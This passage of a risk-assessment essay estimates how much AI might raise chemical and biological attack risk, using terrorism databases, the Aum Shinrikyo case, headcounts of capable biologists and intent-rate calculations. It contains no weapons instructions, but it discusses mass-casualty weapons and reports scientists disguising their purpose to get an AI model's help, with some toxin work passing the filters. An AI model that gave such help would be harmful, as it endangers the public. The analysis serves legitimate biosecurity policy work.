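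Abandoned plots are the most serious gap, because the people who gave up may be the ones who lacked only knowledge. Binder knows of 32 such plots, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In 2016, for instance, a couple in Britain planned a ricin attack and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney switched from a chemical weapon to a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, the cell went back to a chemical weapon, and the authorities then stopped it. Binder suspects that many people who carried out successful conventional attacks had first looked into chemical or biological weapons and dropped the idea, although nobody has shown this. He thinks failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

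START classes the 309 events that never became attacks as either abandoned or interdicted. If only 32 were abandoned, the authorities must have stopped most of the others, which makes the police look like a much bigger obstacle than ignorance. But that is partly because plots given up in private leave no public record, unlike arrests. Arrests also hide other obstacles, since a plotter whom the police catch in the first month might otherwise have spent the next two years failing in a laboratory.

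### Why chemical weapons need their own answer

Chemical weapons feature in 77 per cent of the events Binder studied and 84 per cent of the attacks, compared with 22 and 10 per cent for biological agents. His percentages imply that about 52 per cent of chemical plots reached an attack or an attempt, compared with 21 per cent of biological ones. Yet he also finds that the people involved generally had no significant chemical or biological skills. Crude chemical attacks evidently don't require much knowledge, so there can't be many people who are held back from one only by a lack of it.

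Such attacks rarely kill many people. START counts 546 known deaths across all 284 attacks in 35 years, with every kind of weapon, or about two per attack. The true total is probably higher, because START lacks figures for some attacks. Only 65 are known to have killed anyone. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it kills more than 10,000 people, about 18 times as many as all these attacks together. A chemical attacker who wants to kill more people needs more poison or a better way to deliver it, because the harm does not spread by itself.

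This makes materials and delivery more important than they are for a contagious weapon. Righetti suggests that chemical plots may often have involved closely monitored substances, whereas general biological equipment is easier to buy. Controls on chemicals are also tighter than in Aum's day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to outlaw chemical weapons and monitor certain precursors, the ingredients used to make them.

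START records criminal cases separately, and in many of them access matters more than education. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal organisation in Hawaii released a toxic chemical in nightclubs five times, using a fumigation company that was part of the enterprise to obtain it. Binder also identifies twelve lone attackers who each killed at least five people, 203 in all. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education.

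Organised groups with the freedom to work have done the most with chemical weapons. At least 43 per cent of the attacks in START's main database took place in or near an active insurgency, and Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists do. He found very little sign of serious biological work among insurgents, but their chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past forty years. AI could speed up that progress and help a group like Aum avoid the mistakes Aum made with delivery. For chemical weapons, the main worry is therefore that people who can already attack would learn to kill more, with beginners who lack instructions a secondary worry.

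### Two readings of the biological failures

Carus found abundant evidence that some people have wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents, and that they lacked the capability. On one reading, this is the situation in which AI is dangerous. Aum had money, staff and the determination to continue through accidents and repeated failures. Fox News, reporting on the CNAS study, called persistence the key to Aum's success with sarin, because terrorists need time for trial and error. A good adviser shortens that process. Danzig's team warned that a group's failures may be less a comfort than a sign that it will eventually succeed if it persists.

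An AI model might also loosen one of the constraints the team found inside the cult. Aum's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but cut them off from people with the right skills. Any group that plans mass murder faces the same choice between recruiting experts and staying hidden. A capable model would offer some of that expertise without anyone new learning of the plan. Part of what looks like an organisational failure would then turn out to be a lack of knowledge.

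On the opposite reading, knowledge was only one of many things past attackers lacked. An article sponsored by the US State Department, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, argues that past state programmes and terrorist plots show how little information achieves by itself. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so learning to work with them takes a long period of trial and error. The article considers that skill a greater barrier than obtaining materials. It reasons that more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results if biological weapons were easy to develop. Whether AI can teach such skill is disputed, but it clearly could not have replaced Aum's leader. The cult's hierarchy gave money and power to people who were poorly placed to judge the work and who continued it after the mice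 survived.

The second reading fits Aum's biological programme better, but extending it to other attackers is risky. Aum had a dozen leaders competing for the favour of an erratic founder. One careful person working alone would have far less money and no helpers, but would not have to please a leader and could admit that an experiment had failed. The anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them, are the only case of that kind, and he already had the knowledge. There is no well-documented case of a competent, patient person working alone who had the materials and a place to work and was stopped only by a lack of knowledge. Either such people are very rare or they gave up without leaving a trace.

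Aum is the closest case we have to a test of whether an attacker lacked only knowledge. If it could have consulted a patient bacteriologist in private, it might have discovered early on that its material was harmless. It would still have had to find, grow and spread something dangerous, with the same founder in charge, the same fear of the police, and the same lieutenants telling the founder what he wanted to hear.

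## How many people could already do it, and what does their inaction show?

The head of Aum's biological programme had trained in virology at Kyoto University and still failed. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds it hard to imagine anyone with that training being unable to assemble a dangerous virus today, according to Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*. If he is right, many people could now make a contagious weapon without AI's help, yet no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with one. One explanation is that few of them are willing, in which case AI would add little risk by making more people able. How well the record supports this explanation depends on how many able people there are, and on how much we can learn from the absence of an event that would be very rare anyway.

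### Counting able people

Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans have what they need to misuse a viral genome, and one is more than a hundred times the other.

Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American research organisation, started with about 100,000 people in university biology, roughly 40,000 academic staff and 60,000 doctoral students. He assumed that three-quarters of them have the basic laboratory skills, that 20 to 30 per cent have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of those who remain could work out the method from published papers. He arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people, though applying all three cuts strictly gives 5,000 to 7,500. Sharkey thought that including industry could multiply his total by 1.5 to 3, giving 9,000 to 30,000.

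Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people because he included technicians and scientists in industry. He assumed that one in ten knows how to carry out the hardest step and that one in ten laboratories has the equipment. He then assumed that only one in a hundred people could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take, which leaves 40 to 70 people.

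Without the last cut, Montague's total would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. About 1 per cent of Montague's starting group pass his tests of skill and equipment, compared with 6 to 10 per cent of Sharkey's, but Montague's larger starting group offsets most of that difference. The gap between 70 people and several thousand comes mainly from whether colleagues would notice somebody working on a private project at night. A chatbot could not supply that privacy, and a scientist who lacks only privacy is not limited by knowledge.

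Worldwide estimates are just as sensitive to single guesses. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) started with the more than two million people who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough to succeed, which gave just over 5,000 people. Popular Science also attributes to him a "back-of-the-napkin" figure of 30,000, assuming somebody else supplies the DNA. Changing the second "one in twenty" to "one in three" would raise the lower figure to roughly the higher one.

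Righetti considers a much broader group. He multiplies the number of Americans who earn doctorates in laboratory biology each year, about 2,600, by 16. He uses 16 years rather than a full working life to allow for the field's growth and for skills that fade or go out of date. He then keeps the 60 per cent or so who could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is roughly 100,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He makes similar calculations for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everybody else.

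| Group | People with enough money | Share who would succeed in a laboratory | Number who would succeed (90% interval) | Number left after practical obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 33,000 (4,000 to 100,000) | 22,000 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 250,000 (20,000 to 1 million) | 100,000 |
| Everybody else | 200 million | 0.05% | 130,000 (8,000 to 500,000) | 49,000 |

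Righetti estimates that 89,000 people in total (interval 23,000 to 405,000) could overcome practical obstacles such as getting materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. The last column adds up to nearly twice 89,000, probably because he gives a median for the total and averages for the groups.

On these figures, more than nine in ten of the people who would succeed in a laboratory have no doctorate in laboratory biology. Righetti's estimate assumes that these hundreds of thousands of people put in the effort, have a working laboratory and face nobody trying to stop them, and many would first have to learn the techniques. A 1 per cent success rate could mean that one graduate in a hundred would reliably succeed, or that every graduate has a slim chance. If every graduate has a slim chance, then any of them who tried would probably fail, and there is no group of able graduates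 whose restraint needs explaining.

The views of the specialists he interviewed would support almost any of these totals. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to copy a known virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could do it with courses and other material online.

All these estimates concern viruses. There is little inaction to explain for chemical weapons, because START's database records hundreds of plots and attacks involving them.

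### Thirty thousand people and no attack

Popular Science says that very few of Esvelt's 30,000 scientists, and perhaps none, want to use their power. If 30,000 people were able to make a contagious weapon throughout the past 25 years and none of them tried, that amounts to 30,000 × 25, or 750,000, person-years without an attempt.

If each person independently has a chance r of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of seeing no attempts is about e^(−750,000r). That falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/750,000, or 4 per million per year. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one attempt would have been above 95 per cent, so 4 per million per year is the 95 per cent upper bound on the intent rate.

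Righetti's central estimate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology is 0.3 attempts per million people per year, far below that bound. He based it on past plots, comparable crimes and forecasts. At that rate, we would expect about 0.2 attempts from 30,000 people in 25 years, with an 80 per cent chance of seeing none. The upper bound would fall to 0.3 per million only if the same 30,000 people made no attempts for more than 300 years.

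The bound depends heavily on the headcount:

| Able people | Person-years in 25 years | Upper bound if nobody tried, per million per year | Attempts expected at 0.3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,750 | 1,700 | 0.0005 |
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 750,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 million | 1.2 | 0.75 |

If Montague is right that only 70 Americans could do it, their inaction is very weak evidence. Even if 100,000 people could, which is the top of Righetti's range for PhDs, a rate of 0.3 per million would still leave a nearly 50% chance of no attempts.

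The inaction of so many people rules out a high rate of attempts, so trained biologists, as a group, are not very dangerous. If one able person in 10,000 tried each year, 30,000 of them would have made about 75 attempts by now. If one in 100,000 tried each year, there would have been seven or eight attempts, and somebody would probably have noticed.

But much lower rates would still matter if AI made millions of people able to make these weapons. At the upper bound of 4 attempts per million people a year, Righetti's 20 million science graduates would make 80 attempts a year. At a hundredth of that rate, they would make four every five years. 30,000 experts would have made only 0.03 attempts in 25 years at that lower rate, so we couldn't tell it apart from zero by looking at their behaviour.

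The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 are a borderline case for this count, because their suspected author was an able scientist but did not use a contagious agent, and because they fall right at the edge of a 25-year window. Counting them as one attempt in 750,000 person-years gives a best estimate of 1.3 attempts per million people per year, four times Righetti's figure. The upper bound rises only from 4 to 6.3 per million, but the 95 per cent lower bound rises from zero to about 0.07 per million. One case is enough to show that people with the skill sometimes have the motive, but the upper bound on the rate is still about ninety times the lower bound.

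It's debatable whether the anthrax letters belong in the calculation. The headcount covers people who can assemble viruses, which is the wrong group for an anthrax attack, and adding anthrax specialists would increase the person-years as well as the attacks. The letters clearly belong if the question is whether skilled biologists ever turn to murder, but if it is how often they try to start epidemics, the count of attacks should stay at zero.

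Even 4 per million is too low an upper bound. There were probably far fewer than 30,000 able people in 2001, when the techniques were newer. If the number grew steadily from almost nothing, the person-years halve and the bound doubles to 8 per million. No attempt has come to light, but some may have failed in secret. If half of all attempts do, the bound doubles again, to 16 per million.

The same check can be applied to Righetti's full model. Across all three groups, he estimates a chance of about 1 per cent a year that some able person makes an attempt, with a range from 0.1 to 8 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of no such attempt in 25 years is 78 per cent, and at 8 per cent a year it is still 12 per cent. The lack of attempts is therefore what his model predicts, and it is only mildly surprising even on his most pessimistic assumptions.

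Some specialists draw a different conclusion from the absence of attacks. David Franz, who led three biological weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, told Discover's *Infectious Defense* that the hardest question people asked him was why a biological terrorist attack had not happened. He answered that it is "not necessarily as easy as everyone says". If he is right, the headcounts are too high, and the lack of attacks partly reflects how hard they are to carry out.

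Willingness is also not the only limit, because attempts would become more frequent if more people had the ability, even if willingness did not rise. At 0.3 attempts per million able people a year, 30,000 able people make an attempt about once every 110 years. If AI gave the ability to another two million people who were as willing as the experts, those two million would make an attempt about every 20 months. If they were only a tenth as willing, they would make one about every 17 years. The experts' restraint would be reassuring only if novices were far less willing than experts, or if AI could not give many novices the ability.

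### Do skill and the wish to kill go together?

The calculation for novices used the experts' intent rate, but experts may be less likely than novices to want to attack. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". In his account, someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable, disciplined personality and a promising career, and so has a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the discipline or the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by giving the loner a virologist's ability.

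If he is right, the experts' restraint is weak evidence about novices. Suppose, for illustration, that one science graduate in a million would try each year if able, and that experts are a tenth as likely to. Thirty thousand experts would then have a 93 per cent chance of making no attempt in 25 years, while 20 million graduates would include 20 willing people every year. Now suppose that 0.3 experts per million would try each year, but only 0.03 graduates per million. The experts would still have an 80 per cent chance of making no attempt, but the graduates would include only 0.6 willing people a year. The experts' record fits both cases, although the danger from novices is more than thirty times greater in the first.

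Righetti's estimates follow the second pattern. He gives PhDs an intent rate ten times that of science graduates and thirty times that of everyone else. He reasons, in part, that experts are more aware that such weapons are an option, and that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

Righetti and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because Amodei is writing about who wants to kill, while Righetti is estimating who would spend at least a month working on a virus. Experts could be less murderous than other people and still make more of the attempts, because murderous non-experts know they would fail and use guns instead. In that case, Righetti's low rate for novices partly reflects their current lack of ability, and it would rise as AI removed that obstacle. His main AI scenario doubles the rate for graduates, but if Amodei is right, the increase may need to be larger.

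Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is evidence against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote but attributes it to a selection effect. When an attack is very difficult, only capable people succeed, even if most people who want to attack are not capable. He predicts that once the difficulty disappears, less capable people with a motive will start to act, as they already do in crimes such as school shootings.

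Selection is a good explanation for why successful attackers were educated, but a weaker one for why some failed attackers were too. Righetti found 13 biological attempts by lone individuals in START's database that involved something other than a toxin. The education of about half of those 13 people is unknown, but at least half of the rest seem to have had an undergraduate education or more. They are in the database because they tried, whether or not they succeeded. A milder version of Amodei's answer still works, because people who know some science may be more confident and so more likely to try. But the sample includes perhaps three or four educated people, which is too few to rely on either explanation.

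Where killing takes little skill, the evidence fits Amodei's prediction better, though not strongly. Most of the plotters Binder studied lacked scientific skills, and Righetti cites a database of serial killers whose average IQ was 94.5, against an American average of 98. That database covers only killers the police identified, and the less intelligent ones may be easier to catch. A gap of a few points would suggest that ability and the wish to kill are nearly unrelated, rather than strongly negatively correlated.

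Groups weaken the protection further, since one member can supply the motive and another the skill. Aum's founder was not a scientist, but he attracted a virologist, a chemist and a doctor who were willing to work on his weapons. Even a strong negative correlation between motive and skill among individuals would not have prevented that.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that bad actors may not use the ability AI gives them. A biological attack is hard to aim, could infect the attacker, and would not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of work, and most disturbed people would not have the patience. He accepts that these obstacles may protect us but calls them "very flimsy protection". He points out that some ideologically motivated terrorists are patient, and that an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

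He also observes that mass murder follows fashions. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and then declined, while mass shootings became more common, and he sees no change in technology that explains this. Killers seem to have copied one another. If he is right, the calculation from 25 quiet years has another weakness, because it assumes a constant rate and independent attempts. One well-publicised attack could inspire several more that no one could have predicted from the earlier record.

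Amodei makes a good case against using experts to predict how novices would behave, but he does much less to show that many novices want to cause mass death. He worries about a large number of malicious people of average ability but doesn't estimate how many there are. School shootings show that unskilled people will kill when the means are easy to get, but not how many of them would choose a weapon that might kill millions of strangers.

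### Who has asked an AI model for help?

Unlike historians of terrorism, AI companies can see what people ask for before they act. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

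All five cases involved working scientists. Three concerned viruses and two venoms and toxins, and several had links to state institutions or state funding. The research had plausible peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers. Anthropic banned the accounts, which had broken its rules on where people may use its models, and said that some users had disguised the purpose of their work. But it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and the headline of The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is rather more alarming than the evidence. The article reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

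Anthropic's filters blocked some requests, but the work in the two toxin cases went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic designed the filters mainly to keep known weapons of mass destruction from novices, not to judge the motives of specialists doing research with medical uses. Not every user got much scientific help, either. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic judged that an older model had mostly given clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another, a model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

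These cases are good evidence that trained scientists want AI help with sensitive biology, and that some will break a company's rules to get it. That gives some support to the experts who worry more about sophisticated actors than about amateurs. The cases are poor evidence about the intent rate, because nobody has established that even one of the five wanted a weapon. People may hide their work from an American company because it does not offer its services in their country.

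The cases also can't show that novices aren't trying. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and part of its search covered only activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, which would turn up professionals and miss a lone amateur. In 30 days of that activity, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic adds that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and that its safeguards would probably stop them. An amateur who asked plainly for a weapon would therefore probably be refused, and might never do anything notable enough for a case study.

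The argument from inaction also fails to account for state programmes that deceive their own staff. Anthropic's historical comparison is with the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Able people who would never choose to attack anyone can still help make a weapon if a state organises the work and conceals its purpose.

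To gauge the size of the group that lacks only knowledge, it would be useful to know how many untrained people asked for help with a weapon, were refused and kept trying. Neither the five cases nor the 30-day search provides that number. Even that count would include many people who were curious, joking or testing the filters.

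## How many people would try if they knew how?

A person who learns how to make a weapon adds to the risk only if they then try to make one. Righetti measures willingness as the share of people able to make a dangerous virus who would spend at least a month on the attempt in a given year. Almost all the experts he consulted thought such willingness was exceptionally rare. Americans commit between 50 and 80 homicides per million people each year, and hardly any killers want hundreds of thousands of strangers to die. But a tiny share of a large population could mean an attempt every year or one every thousand years, and the period of observation is too short to tell which.

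### Building the estimate

The most direct evidence comes from people who have already pursued such weapons. Righetti went through detailed case studies and asked whether each attacker would plausibly have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He also drew on a database by Rose Hadshar, who found about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent. Other cases have probably gone unrecorded, but those two might never have chosen something as specific as engineering a virus. He assumes these errors roughly cancel and estimates two attempts in 30 years. Science graduates lived about 200 million person-years in that period, so the rate is 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year.

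The rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases. Even if both belong in the count, two cases are compatible with any rate from about 0.001 to 0.036 per million person-years, assuming attempts happen at random. The denominator is uncertain too. 200 million person-years over 30 years is an average of fewer than seven million graduates at a time, whereas Righetti elsewhere counts 20 million with enough money to try. Using 20 million throughout would lower the rate to about 0.003. The smaller population may still be fair, because there used to be fewer graduates and the records cover some countries much better than others.

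Righetti estimates a higher rate from other rare crimes, namely attempts to assassinate American presidents, suicides by pilots, mass shootings and serial killings. He thinks attempts to start an epidemic are probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but he also worries that the databases miss many attempts. So he assumes that people around the world try to start epidemics at about the same rate as Americans are publicly known to have tried to kill their president. He puts that rate at 32 attempts per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million.

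Those 400 million person-years can't cover all Americans. Even the 1945 population would have reached that total in less than three years, and Righetti's 32 plots go back to the Second World War. Dividing them among all Americans over that period would give only about 0.002 plots per million person-years. His figure makes sense if he assigns all the attempts, about two every five years, to a group of some five million people, such as science graduates. Using that smaller group raises the rate about fiftyfold.

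The assassination plots also show that poor odds do not deter everyone, since only two of the 32 injured a president. But an assassination may take only a gun and a few hours. Someone willing to attempt that despite the odds may not be willing to spend months in a laboratory for the same chance of success.

Another estimate starts from what people believe. Righetti takes the number of people whose beliefs might lead them to want an epidemic, using a 2018 study of such ideologies by Torres, and multiplies it by the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act on them violently. The result is between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, a 500-fold range. The range is so wide because errors in the two numbers multiply. In an invented example, if one person in 10,000 holds such a belief and one believer in a million acts on it each year, the rate is 0.0001 per million. If both shares are ten times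 higher, it is 0.01. A questionnaire can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a belief this rare, because a few careless or joking answers are enough. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound, since he covers only three ideologies and people also have other motives.

Finally, he surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their estimates ranged from about 1 to 100 attempts per year per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates. Righetti thinks some answers are unreasonably high and suspects the respondents misread the question, so he treats the survey as an upper bound.

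The lack of attacks so far supports Righetti's view that the survey's highest answers are too high. At 100 attempts per million people a year, the roughly 22,000 biologists with doctorates whom he considers able would have made about 55 attempts in the past 25 years. At 1 per million, the expected number is about 0.5, which is consistent with seeing none. The low end of the survey's range for PhDs is therefore still plausible, although it is more than three times the rate Righetti adopts.

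He gives the survey less weight than the past plots and the comparisons with other crimes. His rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about three times the rate from past plots and a third of the rate from assassinations. The table shows all three of his rates and what they would mean if everybody with enough money were able to make a virus.

| Group | Attempts per million per year (interval) | People with enough money | Attempts per year if all of them were able |
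|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 0.3 (0.03 to 3) | 150,000 | 0.045 (0.0045 to 0.45) |
| Science graduates | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 20 million | 0.6 (0.06 to 6) |
| Everybody else | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.3) | 200 million | 2 (0.6 to 60) |

If everyone knew how, the central estimates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or 26 a decade. If, say, half of those people also had the patience, got the materials and avoided the police, the knowledge-limited group would be about 13 people a decade, close to the ten or so in the invented starting case. But the intervals are wide enough to allow anything from a few people a decade to several hundred.

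About three-quarters of the 26 attempts would come from people without a science degree, the group whose rate has the least evidence behind it. The past plots concern science graduates, and the survey ranges cover only graduates and PhDs. The group without science degrees is so large that a small error in its rate matters more than a large error in the rate for PhDs. Tripling its rate would add 40 attempts a decade, compared with less than one from tripling the rate for PhDs.

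### Reasons to expect few attempts, or more

Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. Many want attention for a cause, which they can get far more easily with a bombing or an assassination. An epidemic would also kill the attacker's own supporters, which may have deterred al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Righetti adds that terrorists may distrust untried methods. According to the official American inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks, al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of using several aircraft at once because of the plan's "scale and complexity". Research has found that lone actors usually attempt simpler plots than groups do.

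These are good reasons to expect few attempts, but they mostly describe the typical terrorist. At a rate of 0.03 per million, one person in 33 million would try each year, and that person is bound to be unusual. We can infer that the rate is low because most terrorists would reject a virus, but not whether it is 0.3 or 0.003 per million. Terrorists can also overcome their doubts, as al-Qaeda did about using aircraft.

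Another reason Righetti gives to expect few attempts is that terrorists are often not very strategic. Presumably he means that a poor strategist is unlikely to manage a long scientific project. But this could equally be a reason to expect more attempts. Olvera's argument that attackers prefer bombs and guns depends on them weighing benefits against drawbacks, and an attacker who doesn't might choose a virus for its symbolism.

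The people most likely to be exceptions are those who want mass death for its own sake, or at least don't mind it. They include members of doomsday cults, some violent environmentalists, and extreme anti-natalists, who believe it is wrong to bring people into existence. Righetti reports that Torres found online communities that explicitly discuss using pathogens and accept that bystanders would die.

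Talk of this kind is much more common than violence, which is why the estimate based on beliefs was so low. Righetti notes that followers of some of these ideologies have experimented with AI, and cites his own article about a bombing in Palm Springs, California. That attacker still used a bomb rather than a chemical or biological weapon, as Olvera would have predicted.

Working alone removes some of the usual restraints, because a lone actor has fewer allies to protect and no supporters to lose. A lone actor may also be attracted to a new method because it would shock people and dominate the news. Experts whom Righetti consulted said that Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been more accessible in his day, and they said the same of Aum Shinrikyo. Both examples are guesses about what people would have done in different circumstances, but so is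 every case in the count of past plots. Adding one person like Kaczynski to a count of two would raise the estimate by half.

Several of the experts thought attempts to start an epidemic could plausibly happen once in a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that is a 3 or 4 per cent chance each year. This falls within Righetti's range for people who are already able, so his estimate is consistent with theirs.

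Chemical weapons lack most of the drawbacks that make a virus unattractive. An attacker can choose the place and time, and the poison will not spread to friends in another city, so willing people are easier to find. If 77 per cent of the 593 events in Binder's version of START's database involved chemicals, there have been about 13 chemical events a year worldwide since 1990, or 0.002 per million people per year. This rate counts recorded plots among everyone, able or not, so it can't be compared directly with Righetti's rates. It is also a poor guide to how many people would use a chemical weapon to kill thousands, because the attacks in the database killed only about two people each on average.

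### Attempts that leave no record

The evidence from both past plots and crime comparisons comes from public records, which miss many attempts. American state and local police are not required to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped, according to an FBI document that Righetti quotes.

Ricin suggests how large the gap could be. Some specialists believe that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use it, while the public record shows about one incident every three years. If they are right, the record is too low by a factor of more than 30. Applying the same correction to the two past plots would raise the rate from 0.01 to 0.3 per million science graduates, the top of Righetti's interval.

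There are reasons not to apply it in full. The specialists were describing intentions rather than incidents. They may be counting people who asked a few questions and lost interest, whereas Righetti's rate includes only cases that involved at least a month of effort. He also already allowed for some missing cases by assuming that the two errors in his count cancel out. Outsiders also can't check the impressions that specialists gave in interviews.

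The higher ricin figure, ten intentions a year among roughly 330 million Americans, works out to 0.03 per million a year, the same as Righetti's rate for science graduates and viruses. Ricin is a familiar poison that an attacker can aim at one person, so more people would probably be interested in using it than in starting an epidemic. Righetti's rate may be as high because it covers only people who could make a virus. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that he has badly underestimated intent, even if a great many ricin cases are secret.

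Righetti cites one study in which 26 per cent of lone attackers revealed specific intentions beforehand, and another in which 76 per cent leaked something about their plans. If the authorities learned only of those who revealed specific intentions, there would be about four times as many would-be attackers as they knew of. This correction is much smaller than the one based on ricin, but it comes from attackers known to researchers, and people who gave up or were never caught may have been more discreet.

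### Would easier weapons make more people willing?

People who already want to cause an epidemic but hold back because they think it is impossible are different from people who would consider it only if it became easy. The count of past plots already covers would-be attackers who lacked the means, because it is based on what they would have done if they had been able. Righetti's main AI scenario then doubles the rates for both science graduates and everybody else. The doubling could reflect more people trying because their odds are better, as well as AI changing what people want. But the factor of two is a judgement, and no experiment could ethically test it.

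Violence has changed faster than that before. According to figures that Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in Western countries rose within a few years in the 2010s from fewer than five a year to more than 15. People with no connection to a group carried out half of them. The weapons had long been available, so the increase came from a rise in intent, which had political causes. Studies have also linked media coverage of suicides and public shootings to further cases, which fits Amodei's observation that mass murder follows fashions. Righetti suggests that heavy coverage of a newly discovered virus might prompt several attempts at once.

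If attempts come in waves, a long-run average can be misleading. An average of one attempt every ten years might mean 50 years with none followed by five in a single year. Someone looking only at the quiet years would conclude that hardly anyone was willing to try, and defences that could cope with one attempt might fail against five.

COVID-19 is the best natural test of whether publicity creates interest in biological weapons, and the result was reassuring. The pandemic showed the whole world how much damage a virus can do, yet Righetti cites research indicating that it does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. He cautions that lone actors may react differently. An epidemic would also have killed supporters of both organisations, so they were among the least likely to be tempted.

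COVID-19 showed that viruses are destructive, while warnings about AI could lead people to believe that such weapons may now be within their reach. Batalis thought this belief might attract newcomers. The effect she had in mind did not depend on chatbots being much use, since she wrote when it was still unclear whether they gave any advantage over an internet search. She also thought that beginners might find a chatbot appealing as a "research assistant" because it spares them from learning scientific terminology. Aum provides some support for her view, since its founder evidently paid attention to American warnings about bioterrorism, even if he later decided they were a trick.

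News about AI and weapons can easily exaggerate what people are doing. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) says the users in Anthropic's five cases hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins, and that the cases "added fuel" to the debate about slowing AI down. Nobody has shown that any of those scientists wanted a weapon. Someone who read only a one-line summary might well conclude that others were already making weapons with a chatbot, and that impression could encourage imitators.

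There is no good evidence yet that publicity about AI has had this effect, but it might be too early to see any. Righetti cites a study that found an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, between lone terrorists' first preparations and their arrest. At that pace, someone who started preparing in 2023 because of something they read about chatbots might not appear in court records until 2028.

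AI could also increase the number of willing people by helping to radicalise them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, argues that governments underestimate how far social media algorithms create echo chambers that draw young people towards violence. If she is right, AI could raise the intent rate without teaching anyone any science. Most of the people affected would presumably turn to knives, guns or vehicles, and a test of a chatbot's knowledge of biology would not detect the increase.

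### What the security services know

In his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (Digital Journal, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He was more definite about computer security, where he said AI was "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders. He also spoke of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies" (Adler, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, 2026) and said that drones with AI were adding a new element to the threat.

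Those remarks are evidence that terrorists want AI's help, which is relevant to intent in general. The remark about biological weapons is a warning about what could happen, and it includes no count of plots or suspects from which to estimate a rate. McCallum may have based it on secret information or on the same published evidence everyone else has. Outsiders can't tell which, so the speech is a reason to take the possibility seriously but not to change any of Righetti's figures.

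McCallum also said in the speech that extreme right-wing terrorism "continues to skew young", and mentioned that MI5 was investigating a 13-year-old, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A child that age is very unlikely to have the money, space or freedom to set up a laboratory. Cases like this add to the number of willing people but barely to the number who lack only knowledge. An intent rate that included teenagers would therefore exaggerate the danger unless it also accounted for the other things they lack.

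Righetti expects further research to reduce the uncertainty about intent less than the uncertainty about the other parts of his model, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to do more. Agencies such as MI5 can see intercepted messages, reports from informants, plots that the police stopped quietly and investigations that never reached a court. From these they could work out how many people had seriously looked into a chemical or biological weapon, how many had scientific training, how far each got, and why some gave up. The reasons for giving up matter most because they would distinguish people who lacked knowledge from those who lost interest or decided that a bomb was easier.

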